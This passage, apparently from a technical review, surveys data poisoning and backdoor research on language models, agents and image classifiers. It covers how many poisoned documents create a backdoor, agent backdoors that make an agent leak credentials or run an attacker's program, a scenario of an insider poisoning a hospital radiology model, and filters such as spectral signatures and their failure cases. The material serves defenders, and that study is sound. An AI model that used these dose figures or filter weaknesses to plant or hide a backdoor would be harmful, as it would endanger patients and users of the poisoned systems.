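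To test the models, Das and colleagues wrote 44 questions and answers with advice from an oncologist and expanded them with synonyms to 1,936 pairs. The poisoned models used the promoted terms much more often than the clean ones, but scored almost the same on automatic measures of fluency and overlap with the correct answers. Those measures don't assess whether advice is safe, and the researchers counted how often a term appeared, not how many answers would have hurt a patient. The study is therefore good evidence that poisoned medical advice can read as smoothly as genuine advice, but only weak evidence of how much harm it would do.

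In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024), Han, Nebelung and colleagues inserted false medical facts into a model by directly editing about 1.1% of its weights. Researchers sometimes cite this work alongside the data-poisoning studies above, but it did not poison any data. This kind of attacker needs access to the model file, as the publisher of the downloaded encoder had in the hospital example.

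All of these models are now old, and Nan (2026) warns in *Generative AI and health misinformation* that results from earlier models may overstate some failures of newer ones. Yang and colleagues' comparisons give little reason to expect that here. GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than Llama 2, so better general ability doesn't obviously help a model that trains on bad answers.

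### From the laboratory to the hospital

Abtahi and colleagues' framework is a detailed attempt to apply poisoning research to hospitals, drawing on 41 security studies, but it mixes measured results with hypothetical scenarios. According to its abstract, 100 to 500 poisoned examples can compromise "health care AI systems", but most of the experiments behind that range had little to do with health care. The figures for radiology and pathology come mainly from standard collections of everyday photographs, with some medical images. Those for hospital scheduling come from simulations.

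The framework also assumes that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the training data. There is evidence of this for language models, though Yang and colleagues' results on patient notes show that some attacks do depend on the share. The assumption is an extrapolation for a radiology model trained on a million scans, so the 250 scans in the hospital example might not be enough for the 90% success rate assumed above.

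The rest of the framework consists of eight scenarios, none of which has happened. Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. In the most elaborate one, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. Software that takes notes for doctors records the visits accurately, and the health system later trains its models on the records. The estimated cost is $20,000 to $200,000. Scenarios like this are useful for finding overlooked routes into the data, but they don't show how likely such an attack is.

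The framework's most convincing point is that poisoning can cause errors that look like ordinary bias. Suppose a poisoned model misses more tumours in one ethnic group. Medicine already has many such disparities. For decades, for example, a race-based formula for kidney function delayed Black patients' access to transplant evaluation. Investigators might therefore assume that the training data contained too few patients from the group, and collect more scans without removing the poisoned ones. The attacker may not need a visible trigger, since earlier research has shown that AI models can recognise a patient's race from medical images.

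Random disagreement can hide a backdoor too. Abtahi and colleagues put disagreement between radiologists at 3% to 5% of cases, even on expert panels. If a second reader read all 60,000 cases and disagreed with the model on 4%, there would be 2,400 disagreements a month. A backdoor that caused 270 more would stand out, because chance moves the total by only about 50 either way. But if only 1% of the patients with the trigger have a tumour, the backdoor adds fewer than three disagreements a month, too few to notice in the total.

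To find the paid patients, an investigator would have to compare the records of many people at several clinics. The US health privacy law (HIPAA) and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restrict such comparisons. Abtahi and colleagues call this a legal paradox, since investigators need evidence to justify the analysis that would produce the evidence. They also concede that both laws allow processing for health care operations and legitimate security purposes, and that the obstacles are practical rather than absolute. Many institutions avoid large searches through identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. In federated learning, where hospitals train locally and share only changes to the model's weights, the operator never sees the scans.

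EU law now helps somewhat with bias but less with poisoning. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, and the new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An operator could use it to find the gap in tumour detection. But the article forbids passing the data to other parties, so it would not help 20 hospitals pool records to trace the gap's source.

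### Malware, driving and fraud

There is less evidence from other fields, and most of it shows whether an attack works, not how much harm it does. In driving, the standard example is Gu and colleagues' BadNets, in which a backdoored classifier of US street signs classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The test covered only the classifier, whereas a real car also has maps, other sensors and perhaps an attentive driver. Estimating the number of crashes would require knowing how often the car would still fail to stop despite these safeguards.

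The poisoning of VirusTotal was a real incident in malware detection, but there is no count of the computers infected as a result. Even a good count of missed files would be a poor measure of harm, because a single missed file can shut down a company's network. Counting the harmful commands that AI agents run on a computer has the same limitation, since one may be enough to cause serious harm.

There is even less public evidence on what poisoning costs in fraud detection. The hospital formula needs a change here because fraudsters submit the triggered transactions themselves. They choose what share carries the trigger and can send as many transactions as they like until the bank notices. With stolen cards, that may take only weeks, since customers dispute charges they don't recognise. In money laundering, no customer disputes the transactions, so a backdoor in a detection model could last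 much longer.

### Legal duties in the EU and the US

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, high-risk systems must be accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* text requires them to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The law firm Lewis Silkin notes that the article lists data poisoning and model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components) among the threats to address "where appropriate". The law sets no maximum attack success rate and prescribes no particular test. It is unclear whether "unauthorised third parties" includes the hospital insider, who has permission to submit scans but not to falsify them.

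Article 15 separately requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which the law calls feedback loops. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses these loops as a source of accidental change in the data, but they can also help a backdoor persist. In the hospital example, the backdoored model labels about 270 cases with the trigger "healthy" each month, some correctly and some wrongly. If radiologists accept those labels and the hospitals add the cases to the training data, each month adds roughly as many examples linking the trigger to "healthy" as the insider originally planted.

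None of this applies to medical devices yet. Late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legal news service Mondaq confirms that the later date covers medical devices. As of October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared, so developers still lack an official EU standard for showing that a system resists poisoning.

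The duties could also shrink before they take effect. The amendments allow the European Commission to limit Article 15 for products whose own safety laws protect people equally well, and the Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. LexisNexis' *European Commission seeks to ease AI Act burden* (2025) describes another Commission proposal, which would move medical devices to a part of the Act where most high-risk rules do not apply directly.

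The rules cover a system that was already on the market when they started to apply only if its design later changes significantly. Separate provisions apply to systems that public authorities use. Whether the rules cover an existing model that is retrained every month largely depends on whether retraining counts as a significant change in design.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI as a medical device when its intended use is to diagnose or treat disease. Nan points out that most public chatbots fall outside these rules, even when people ask them for medical advice. To update an approved device, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

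Abtahi and colleagues criticise the FDA for focusing on gradual loss of performance rather than deliberate attacks. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices does list data poisoning as a threat. But if an FDA-authorised update plan tests accuracy only on ordinary scans, a backdoored update can pass and reach patients without further FDA review.

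## How many poisoned examples an attack needs

The figure of 250 planted scans in the hospital example is a guess taken from an experiment on language models. The operator needs at least a plausible number, because testing a filter or repair method starts with planting a known amount of poison, the test dose, in a copy of the training data. A dose too small to create a backdoor will make a useless defence seem to work, while one far larger than a real attacker could manage may be unrealistically easy to find.

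### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which makes eight set-ups. For each set-up, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data, and ran each of these counts with three random seeds, which fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples.

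The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of the model's text (how hard it is to predict) with and without the trigger, and judged text noticeably broken if perplexity rose by more than 50. The rise passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. They tested no number in between, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range.

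The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 260 billion. Its poisoning rate by tokens was therefore

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} = \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%.$$

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens used to train a 600-million-parameter model. The share differed about 22-fold between the two models, but the attack worked equally well on both.

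The team found the same pattern with the backdoor that switches a model from English to German. To save money, they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model from saved checkpoints. Checkpoints from a quarter of the way through training, halfway and near the end all learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned examples, although the last had been trained on four times as much clean text as the first.

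Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach because almost any nonsense counts as a success. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model had learned to follow instructions. Gibberish is also a fairly mild harm, since users can see that something is wrong. The result shows that 250 documents can create a backdoor, but the 72 models never went through the post-training that a commercial model gets, so it doesn't show whether the backdoor would remain in a released model.

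### Doses in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less data, so an attacker's examples can easily make up a large share of it. Their number still seems to matter more than their share. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples so that it would answer harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The curve they fitted to the results reaches 80% success at about 30 poisoned examples for the smallest dataset and 34 for the largest, though the exact values depend on the type of curve. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the language-switching backdoor, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave over 80% success at all three dataset sizes they tried.

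In the Llama experiment, the data included one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal, for every harmful request with it. The clean examples added in large numbers were harmless instructions. The experiment therefore shows that adding a lot of unrelated clean data doesn't weaken the attack, but it doesn't show what a large surplus of refusals would do.

The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising it 16-fold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. Outside attackers usually don't know the learning rate, and defenders who copy the number of poisoned examples from someone else's experiment often don't know it either.

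More demanding behaviour seems to need more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made a 4-billion-parameter agent leak the user's credentials once the system date reached a certain year. They trained 161 versions with 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. No version with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached 90% success, even when almost half the data was poisoned, and success became common only from about 1,000. That is at least ten times the number that made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch languages, though the models and training settings also differed.

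Chance strongly affected the results near the threshold. Four runs with the same data counts but different seeds ended with almost identical training losses, yet their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A tester who ran only one of them could have reported either a failed attack or a nearly perfect one.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that using too much poison can make a backdoor easier to notice. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor often activated without its trigger. Of the 27 models successfully backdoored this way, 20 misbehaved on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of the other 36 successfully backdoored models.

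A complicated trigger also requires more poisoned examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tests triggers that require up to ten strings to appear together. Even with 10,000 examples, some runs failed when the trigger required nine strings, and most failed when it required ten. An attacker who wants a trigger that nobody will set off by accident may therefore need more poisoned examples.

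### Clean training after the poison

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on the training that follows them. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, the language-switching backdoor weakened slowly. In the Llama experiment, training on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoned ones brought the attack success rate close to zero, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. An attacker who can't control the order of the data therefore does best if the developer shuffles it, as most do.

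Training directly against the backdoor's behaviour works much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could choose such examples only by luck. The exception is behaviour that every developer trains against anyway, such as giving harmful answers.

### Agents built on poisoned pretraining

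Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the most realistic test so far of whether poison survives post-training, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents, which carry out requests by typing commands on the user's computer. The clean stage consisted of example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and practice on tasks that a program can check. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server.

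Models of three sizes were each trained on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned tokens made up about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, and the other was ordinary text that occurs naturally on the target's computers. The table gives averages over three seeds at the end of post-training.

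| Trigger and measure | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text, at least one success in 32 attempts | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary text, single attempt | 0.7% | 10.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, at least one success in 32 attempts | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, single attempt | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-attempt measure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an attack that takes over a computer, but the hospital formula needs the single-attempt figure because it multiplies the number of cases by the attack success rate.

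The gap between the two triggers probably isn't due to the triggers alone. The ordinary text appeared in requests to set up a system, where downloading and running a script is a natural thing to do. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, and the team had removed any that involved downloading or installing. (Models trained without poison never ran the attacker's program in either test.)

Repeated attempts help the attacker less than one might expect. One of the 4-billion-parameter models responded to the rare string in 3.96% of single attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 would be

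$$1-(1-0.0396)^{32} \approx 73\%.$$

The actual share was 20%. The backdoor worked fairly often on a minority of requests and almost never on the rest, so a tester who tries one request many times may learn little about the others.

All these figures are for poison written as ordinary prose. Poison written as sample conversations did much worse, reaching 3.2% in 32 attempts with the ordinary trigger on the largest model and 0.0% with the rare string.

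Lower doses were far weaker. With the rare string and the largest model, the attack succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on 0.8% of requests with 50,000 poisoned documents, and on 1.4% with 2,500. The 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of the training tokens, the lowest rate at which the attack still worked on that model. But that result comes from only 14 of 1,000 requests in a single training run, and the single-attempt success rate was 0.07%. Less poison is unlikely to work better, and Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. With 250 documents, they saw no successes in five runs across the three model sizes.

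Chance may also explain why one model with less poison reached a higher rate than models with more. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on a smaller corpus with 50,000 poisoned documents reached 20.8% with the rare string, while the three models of that size with ten times as much poison ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%.

So the 250-document result does not apply to this attack. The backdoor must produce one particular command, in a format the model first sees after pretraining, and must survive training on thousands of clean examples of typing commands. It is unknown which of these requirements most increases the number of poisoned examples needed.

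### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues tested poison without a trigger. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival (Boeing over Airbus, for example) and measured how often a model gave a higher probability to answers favouring the promoted company. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens poisoned.

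Graf and colleagues report poison doses as shares of the training data. Each model was trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so these shares can be converted into counts. The table pairs small models with models about ten times larger that were trained on similar amounts of poison. The effect is the increase in percentage points over a clean model of the same size, measured before instruction tuning (post-training on example conversations).

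| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Effect | Larger model | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.3 million | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | +9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | +11.1 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 million | 150 million, 0.01% | +16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | +11.2 |
| 2.6 to 2.8 million | 65 million, 0.1% | +18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | +17.6 |
| 5 to 6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | +20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | +18.7 |

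The effects nearly match in three of the four rows, although the poisoned share differs tenfold. This suggests that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share for planted opinions, which have to compete with clean data about the same companies. The evidence is indirect because model size changes along with the share.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, and it removed more in the larger models:

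| Model size | Effect of 0.1% poison before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The scores come from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, so differences of one or two points mean little. At the lowest dose, the effect after tuning shows no clear trend with size. But at 0.1%, the decline is too large to dismiss, and it is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found.

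### Why the two size trends differ

The dose doesn't explain the difference. Graf and colleagues kept the share of poison constant, so their largest model was trained on 20 times as much of it as their smallest, yet kept less of its effect. The variety of the poisoned texts may matter. Graf and colleagues used 40 texts for each pair of companies, so at the highest dose the largest model must have been trained on each one about 26,000 times, while Hu and colleagues wrote hundreds of thousands of different documents. A model trained on the same idea in many contexts may be better able to apply it after post-training has changed the format.

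The choice of measure probably explains a little. Counting an attack on an agent as successful if at least one of 32 attempts works makes the attack look stronger, but the single-attempt success rates also rise with model size. A more serious problem is that the agent must write out a complete command for the attack to succeed, which a small model may do badly, while even a tiny model can rank two sentences. Some of the rise with size may therefore come from general skill rather than better memory of the poison.

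Among many differences in the training recipes, Graf and colleagues stopped after instruction tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues added two more stages. Those extra stages didn't create the upward trend, because it was already present after instruction tuning with the ordinary trigger (14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0%). The content of the example conversations may still have contributed.

The planted behaviour seems the most likely explanation. Clean post-training data almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to weaken the model's response to it, much as clean emails left the trigger's weight unchanged in the toy spam filter. A preference between two companies, by contrast, affects every comparison of them, and ordinary chat data may weaken it by teaching a model to answer comparisons more neutrally. Larger models may learn this better. Earlier work that Souly and colleagues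 cite fits this account. In it, gibberish backdoors survived post-training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers, which safety training directly opposes, mostly did not.

The direct test would be to plant both kinds of poison in the same models and give them the same post-training, but none of these teams did so. The two studies also barely overlap in model size, and the largest model in either has 4 billion parameters. They are not yet enough evidence to conclude that larger models are safer against planted opinions or more exposed to every backdoor.

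### When the share matters

For attacks that aim to make a model worse in general, the poisoned share is still the natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how a model's perplexity on clean text rises with the poisoned share of tokens, $\varepsilon$. In their training runs the relative increase roughly followed

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

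where $C$ and the exponent $a$ changed with model size and training time, and $a$ was generally not a whole number.

That is odd, because a simple argument gives $a = 2$. A fully trained model is at a minimum of the loss. A little poison moves the weights by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near a smooth minimum the loss grows with the square of that distance. Using ten times less poison should therefore reduce the damage by a factor of a hundred.

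To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues solved a model of linear regression in which a few rare examples have extremely large values. These extremes are more common when a number $q$ is lower. The training method clips values above a limit. A low limit discards useful information from rare clean examples, while a high limit gives the poisoned examples more influence, so the best limit depends on the amount of poison. With the best limit, the damage follows one of two laws, depending on the amount of data per weight.

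| Situation | What the poison does | Damage | Effect of removing 99% of the poison, if $q=2$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few examples per weight | Ruins the few weights it touches | $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$ | Damage falls 10-fold |
| Many examples per weight | Mixes with many clean examples at every weight | $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ | Damage falls 100-fold |
| Smooth valley | Moves all weights slightly | $\varepsilon^{2}$ | Damage falls 10,000-fold |

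When data are scarce, a filter that removes 99% of the poison could be much less useful than it sounds. (If extremes are very common, with $q$ below about 1.24, the first two rows change places.) The formulas are exact only for the regression model. Halder and colleagues say the link to language models depends on modelling assumptions they have not established, and they did not measure backdoors.

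For backdoors too, theory does not yet explain why the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant as the data grows. In Seddik and Seddik's model with a learned feature, a 22-fold fall in the poisoned share requires a trigger about 2.2 times stronger. Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger throughout and found that the attack worked just as well. Their trigger may have been stronger than it needed to be, even for the largest model. But in the theory, the success of a trigger of fixed strength depends on the poisoned share, so the number of poisoned examples needed should still grow in proportion to the data.

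### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that make an image classifier mislabel one chosen picture. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and poisoned 1% of the images without changing any labels. For each of 100 pictures of planes, they tried to force each of the nine wrong labels, with eight training runs per attempt.

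The average success rate was 78.94%, but this is a poor guide to individual targets. The attack succeeded in every run for 58.67% of the picture-and-label combinations, and in fewer than 40% of runs for 17.44% of them.

Xu and colleagues could often predict which pictures would resist. They trained clean models many times and recorded how consistently each picture got the right label during training. For the planes with the most consistent labels the attack succeeded 47.28% of the time, compared with 93.83% for the least consistent. The difference grew at lower doses, as a test on pictures of dogs showed:

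| Poisoning rate (by images) | Poisoned images | Success on the most consistent pictures | On the least consistent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

The attack worked better on easy target images with 50 poisoned images than on hard ones with 125. The number of poisoned images this kind of attack needs therefore means little without a description of the target.

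A real attacker would probably do worse than these figures in most cases. The attacker in the experiment knew the training data, the model's design and the training method, and success falls sharply when attackers have to work with a substitute model. Some apparent successes would also have happened without poison. In a wider set of 9,000 combinations, a clean model already gave the attacker's label in 1,135. Xu and colleagues excluded these cases from part of their analysis.

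The predictor failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. The least consistent pictures there were sometimes the hardest to attack. Rare diseases pose a similar problem, so a hospital should check the method before relying on it. The method also does not apply to backdoors, whose difficulty depends more on the trigger than on the individual picture.

### Choosing a test dose

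A sensible starting point is the smallest count that worked in the most similar published experiment.

| Attack | Failed at | Worked at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish, planted in pretraining | 100 documents | 250 |
| Language switching, planted in fine-tuning | Not clearly bounded | 50 to 90 examples |
| Credential leak by an agent, planted in fine-tuning | Fewer than 750 examples | About 1,000 |
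| Agent's command, planted in pretraining, after clean post-training | 250 documents | 2,500 (barely); 500,000 (reliably, for one trigger) |
| One chosen image, in a small classifier | Depends on the image | 50 to 500 images |

The tester then trains undefended copies of the model with a tenth of that count, the full count and ten times the count, using several seeds for each. The test dose is the smallest one that creates the backdoor in most runs. The tester should try a defence at that dose and at ten times that dose, up to the most an attacker could supply under the threat model. The tester should report both the count and the poisoning rate, because general damage and some triggerless attacks depend on the rate.

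Even when the published experiment is a close match, the margin of error is about tenfold in either direction. Changing the learning rate changed the dose by a factor of 4.5 in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and in the gibberish experiment the dose that succeeded was 2.5 times the dose that failed. Multiplied together, these factors give about 11. The margin is much wider if the behaviour or the training stage is different, since the doses in the table range from 50 to 500,000.

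A failed attack is weak evidence of safety if it was tried in only a few runs. If none of $n$ runs produces a backdoor, the chance that a run produces one could still be as high as $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ at the 95% confidence level. That is 63% after three runs and 26% after ten. Few developers can afford ten pretraining runs, but they can resume training from a saved checkpoint, as Souly and colleagues did.

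No row of the table matches a radiology model trained on a million scans. For lack of a better estimate, the hospital operator could start with 250 poisoned scans and also test 25 and 2,500. All three amounts are within the insider's limit of 5,000, which equals one hospital's monthly batch. If the backdoor appears only at 2,500, the insider would have to falsify half a month's scans or spread the poison over several months.

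## Filtering training data by the model's own representations

Once the hospital operator has a test dose, it can try out defences. The most direct one is to find the poisoned scans and delete them before training the model that doctors will use. Inspecting the scans may not reveal much, because a trigger can be a few pixels in an image that differs from every other image in thousands of harmless ways. One family of filters therefore first trains a model on the suspect data, then looks for the poison in the model's learned representations.

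### Why training makes poison easier to find

In the toy spam filter, an email with the trigger differs from the same email without it by a single 1 in a long list of features. After training, the trigger's weight is so large that this 1 affects the filter's output more than almost any word does.

Similarly, to answer "healthy" for a scan that shows a tumour, a neural network has to push the scan's representation a long way in a direction that favours "healthy", which it doesn't have to do for a scan of a healthy lung. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) argued in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that training rewards a network for amplifying the trigger, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label.

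Experiments have found that poisoned examples can be easier to identify from a model's representations than from the inputs themselves. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried to sort poisoned images of handwritten digits from clean ones when 10% of each class was poisoned. They sorted 58.6% of images correctly using the raw pixels and 99.97% using the representations. In *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) found that word counts did not separate poisoned programs from clean ones, but some of the learned representations did.

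The representations therefore have to come from a model that has trained on the suspect data. If the operator used the downloaded encoder without training it on that data, the insider's trigger would probably again have no more effect on the representations than any other few pixels.

### The spectral-signature filter

The best-known filter of this kind is the one that Tran and colleagues proposed. A survey from August 2026, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), still cites it among current defences. It works as follows:

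1. Train a model on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the examples that share a label and compute each one's representation $r_i$, usually from one of the last layers.
3. Subtract the average representation of the class, $\bar r$, from each of them, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Find the matrix's top singular vector $v$, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
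5. Give each example the score $\tau_i = \big((r_i-\bar r)\cdot v\big)^2$, its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Delete the highest-scoring examples, 1.5 times as many as the most poisoned examples the class might contain.
7. Do this for every class, then train a new model from scratch on what remains.

Tran and colleagues prove that this can work if the poisoned and clean examples of a class are far enough apart. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisoned share of the class, $\mu_c$ and $\mu_p$ the average representations of its clean and poisoned examples, and $\sigma^2$ the most that either group varies in any direction. The condition is

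$$\lVert \mu_c-\mu_p\rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

There is then a cut-off score such that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples score above it and less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones score below it. This guarantee still allows many false flags. With 4,750 clean and 250 poisoned examples, $\varepsilon$ is 5%, so the cut-off could catch as few as 238 poisoned examples and wrongly flag as many as 237 clean ones, which would make almost half of the flags wrong.

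To see where the condition comes from, suppose 100 scans carry the label "healthy" and five of them are poisoned. The clean and poisoned scans both vary by one unit in every direction ($\sigma = 1$), so the condition requires a squared distance of $6/0.05 = 120$, or about 11 units. If the clean scans centre on 0 along one axis and the poisoned ones on 11, the class average is 0.55. The gap between the groups adds $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 11^2 \approx 5.75$ to the variance along this axis, which makes it 6.75, compared with 1 along any other axis. The top singular vector therefore points from the clean scans towards the poisoned ones. A typical poisoned scan scores $(11-0.55)^2 \approx 109$, while even a clean scan three units out on the far side scores only about 13. Deleting the seven highest scores removes all five poisoned scans and two clean ones.

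The condition requires a larger distance when the poison is rarer. The insider's 250 scans are about 0.25% of a month's "healthy" scans, and at that share it requires 49 units instead of 11. The filter may still work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the best constant.

Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, with a pixel or a small shape as the trigger. In their main results, the attack succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time before filtering. After one round of filtering and retraining, the success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a clean network makes the same mistake. The filter could not detect the poison when they ran it on the raw pixels.

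A filter can work without removing every poisoned example, as long as it leaves fewer than the attack needs. In its worst run, this filter missed 57 of 250 poisoned images, yet the attack's success rate still fell from 74% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean network.

A real defender would lose more training data than the experiments suggest. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi point out that the evaluation assumed the defender knew which class the attacker was targeting. A defender who doesn't know has to filter all ten classes, and if each might contain 250 poisoned images, that means deleting 3,750 images to remove at most 250 poisoned ones.

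### When ordinary variation hides the poison

Suppose the healthy scans in the small case also vary along a second axis because the hospitals use different makes of scanner. The variance along that axis is 16, more than the 6.75 along the poison's axis, so the top singular vector now lies along the scanner axis. The poisoned scans then get ordinary scores, and the filter deletes scans from unusual machines.

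*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) found that this happens in practice. With a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10, the spectral filter removed the backdoor when there were 512 or more poisoned images but failed when there were between about 64 and 256. This range matters because 125 poisoned images gave the attack a 63% success rate. In the same range, the filter deleted clean images and left the poisoned ones, so the retrained model responded to the trigger more often than it would have with no filter. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clustering methods also have difficulty separating single-pixel poison on CIFAR-10.

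Hayase and colleagues fix this by rescaling the representations so that the clean data vary equally in every direction, a step called whitening. In the hospital case, this means dividing the scanner axis by 4. The variance is then 1 along the scanner axis and 6.75 along the poison's axis, so the poison's axis again has the larger variance.

But the defender does not know which scans are clean. An ordinary variance estimate includes the poison, so it would be 6.75 on the poison's axis, and whitening would shrink that to 1 as well, erasing the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which a filter that whitens this way doesn't reduce the poisoned share of the data at all. Hayase and colleagues instead use robust covariance estimation, which limits how much a small group of extreme examples can affect the estimate.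 They also score each example along several directions instead of one. With the single-pixel trigger, this method removed the backdoor at every dose they tried.

The theory behind the method assumes that clean representations follow a bell curve and requires on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of values in a representation and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of examples that are poisoned. For the 4,096 values in the CIFAR-10 network and 5% poison, that is nearly 7 billion examples, but each class has only 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore compress the representations first. How well the method works depends on how far they compress, and keeping 60 dimensions, which seems a moderate choice, can make it fail completely.

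### Splitting each class in two

In activation clustering, Chen and colleagues use the same representations but look for groups instead of outliers. After training a model on the suspect data, they take the last hidden layer's outputs for each class, reduce them to about ten dimensions and use k-means to divide them into two compact clusters.

K-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison, so the defender must then decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues offer three ways to do this. Comparing the clusters' sizes requires the least computation. Clean classes tended to split roughly in half, though sometimes 70 to 30, so a very small cluster is suspicious. Another way is to use the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. The most reliable method in their tests was to train a new model without one of the clusters and use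 it to label the excluded examples. The new model usually gives clean examples the label they already have and poisoned ones the label they had before the attacker changed it.

The results were nearly perfect on digits, traffic signs and film reviews, but at least 10% of the targeted class was poisoned in each case. On the traffic signs, smaller amounts failed to create a backdoor. The silhouette score was less dependable, since two of the ten poisoned classes scored 0.09 and 0.10, while clean classes scored up to 0.11. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found a much larger overlap, with many clean sets scoring higher than sets that contained triggered images. But its triggers work on models that nobody had poisoned, so the result doesn't directly measure how well clustering finds planted data.

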